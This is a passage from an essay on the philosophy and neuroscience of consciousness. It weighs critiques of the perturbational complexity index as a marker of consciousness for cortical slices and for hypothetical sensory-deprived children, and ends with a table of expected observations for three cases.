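Cecconi and colleagues grant that high complexity appears necessary for consciousness, but they see no evidence that it is sufficient. Experience seems to have other general features, such as a first-person point of view and a present moment, which a complex network might lack. Even if the network had some kind of experience, it might lack the sense that the experience is its own, and they think this sense may be necessary for suffering.

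In *From Complexity to Consciousness*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini answer the charge that they reduce experience to a number by distinguishing a marker of consciousness from a definition of it. Crying is a marker of pain, but pain does not consist of crying. Similarly, a single number can indicate consciousness even if consciousness has many dimensions. This is a good reply, but it does not address the more serious worry of whether the marker is reliable in cases where nobody can check it.

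Cecconi and colleagues illustrate that worry with body temperature. A woman at rest with a temperature of 40°C is ill, but a healthy bird has about the same temperature, so someone who used the human range would wrongly conclude that the bird was sick. Slices of cortex in a dish score about 0.2 on an adapted version of PCI, which would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but nobody knows what 0.2 means for a slice. To find out, researchers would need reports or behaviour from the system, and an island of awareness by definition provides neither.

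Bayne, Seth and Massimini agree that researchers cannot directly compare a slice's score with a person's, because they obtain the two with different techniques and at different scales. But they point out that anyone who thinks animals are conscious already applies human markers to beings that cannot report. The systems they have in mind also consist of neurons, so doubts about whether silicon could be conscious do not apply to them. Finally, they say that complexity accompanies consciousness and also helps explain why experience is both unified and rich, which gives researchers a reason to rely on it in new cases.

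The comparison with animals is only partly convincing. We also judge animals by what they do, such as guarding a wound or avoiding a place where they were hurt, and an isolated brain has no behavior to observe. The appeal to explanation is stronger, but it relies on a link between complexity and the unity of experience that supporters and critics of integrated information theory disagree about.

### How much this matters for the child

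The calibration problem is smallest in Case A, because some people in this condition or close to it can report their experiences. Researchers could measure PCI in deafblind adults who use a tactile language, both awake and in deep sleep, then ask what they experienced. They could also test people born blind and people born deaf, who are much easier to find. If the threshold of 0.31 worked for all these groups, there would be little reason to distrust it for an older child who had not learned a language. The child's behaviour would also provide evidence, so researchers would not have to rely on the score alone.

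In Case B, no comparable person could report anything, so researchers could instead compare the child's PCI across its own states. If it was high during apparent waking, fell in deep sleep and rose again afterwards, the pattern would match the one seen in people who can report, even if the threshold was different. A grimace during an internal pain would add some support. The comparison still assumes the child is conscious in at least one of those states, since PCI could rise and fall in a brain that was never conscious.

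Other measurements in Case B would have to use signals from the body. An experimenter could move the child's arm and record the response, or average the EEG around each heartbeat. By analogy with blind and deaf people, the areas for sight, sound and touch might all respond to such signals. This is a guess, because researchers have studied the loss of touch, smell and taste much less than the loss of sight and hearing, as Kupers and Ptito note.

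The criticism applies fully in Case C. The brain would have developed without any of the input that shaped the brains of the people on whom PCI was tested, and neither reports nor behaviour could correct a mistaken threshold. A high score would still show that a human cortex could respond as the cortex of a conscious person does. A low score would be harder to interpret. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, link the low complexity of unresponsive patients to brief silences in cortical activity, like those of deep sleep. If such silences interrupted the response in the child's brain, its score would be low even if its wiring was rich. PCI measures what the cortex can do in its present state, not what it could do if something woke it.

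PCI could also provide the independent measure of complexity needed to test premise 1 fairly. But researchers could not use the same score as evidence that the child is conscious, because they would be assuming the connection they wanted to test. In Case A, they could use the score to measure complexity and the child's behaviour to judge consciousness. In Case C, there is no behaviour by which to judge consciousness, so PCI could not test premise 1.

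| Case | Expected or possible observation | Basis | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unused visual and auditory areas respond to touch | Data from blind and deaf people; limited data from deafblind children | These areas have working connections, but the response alone does not show consciousness |
| A | Sleep and waking alternate, perhaps at shifting times, with weak alpha waves | Inferred from blind people | The system that controls arousal works; weak alpha waves are no sign of unconsciousness |
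| A | PCI is above 0.31 when the child is awake and falls in deep sleep | Inferred from adults who can report | Together with purposeful behaviour, strong evidence that the child is conscious when awake |
| B | The cortex responds to heartbeats and limb movements, perhaps over unusually wide areas | Inferred | Signals from the body reach the cortex, whether or not the child feels them |
| B | PCI rises on waking and falls in deep sleep | Possible, but untested | Moderate evidence of consciousness during waking |
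| C | Stimulating the nerves of the body produces no response in the cortex | Follows from the definition of the case | Nothing about whether the child is conscious |
| C | PCI is high | Possible, but untested | Some evidence of consciousness, which nobody could check against reports or behaviour |
| C | PCI is low and slow waves continue almost without a break | Inferred, mainly from infants under spinal anaesthesia and from unresponsive patients | Probably little or no experience at the time, but no proof that the brain lacks the necessary connections |
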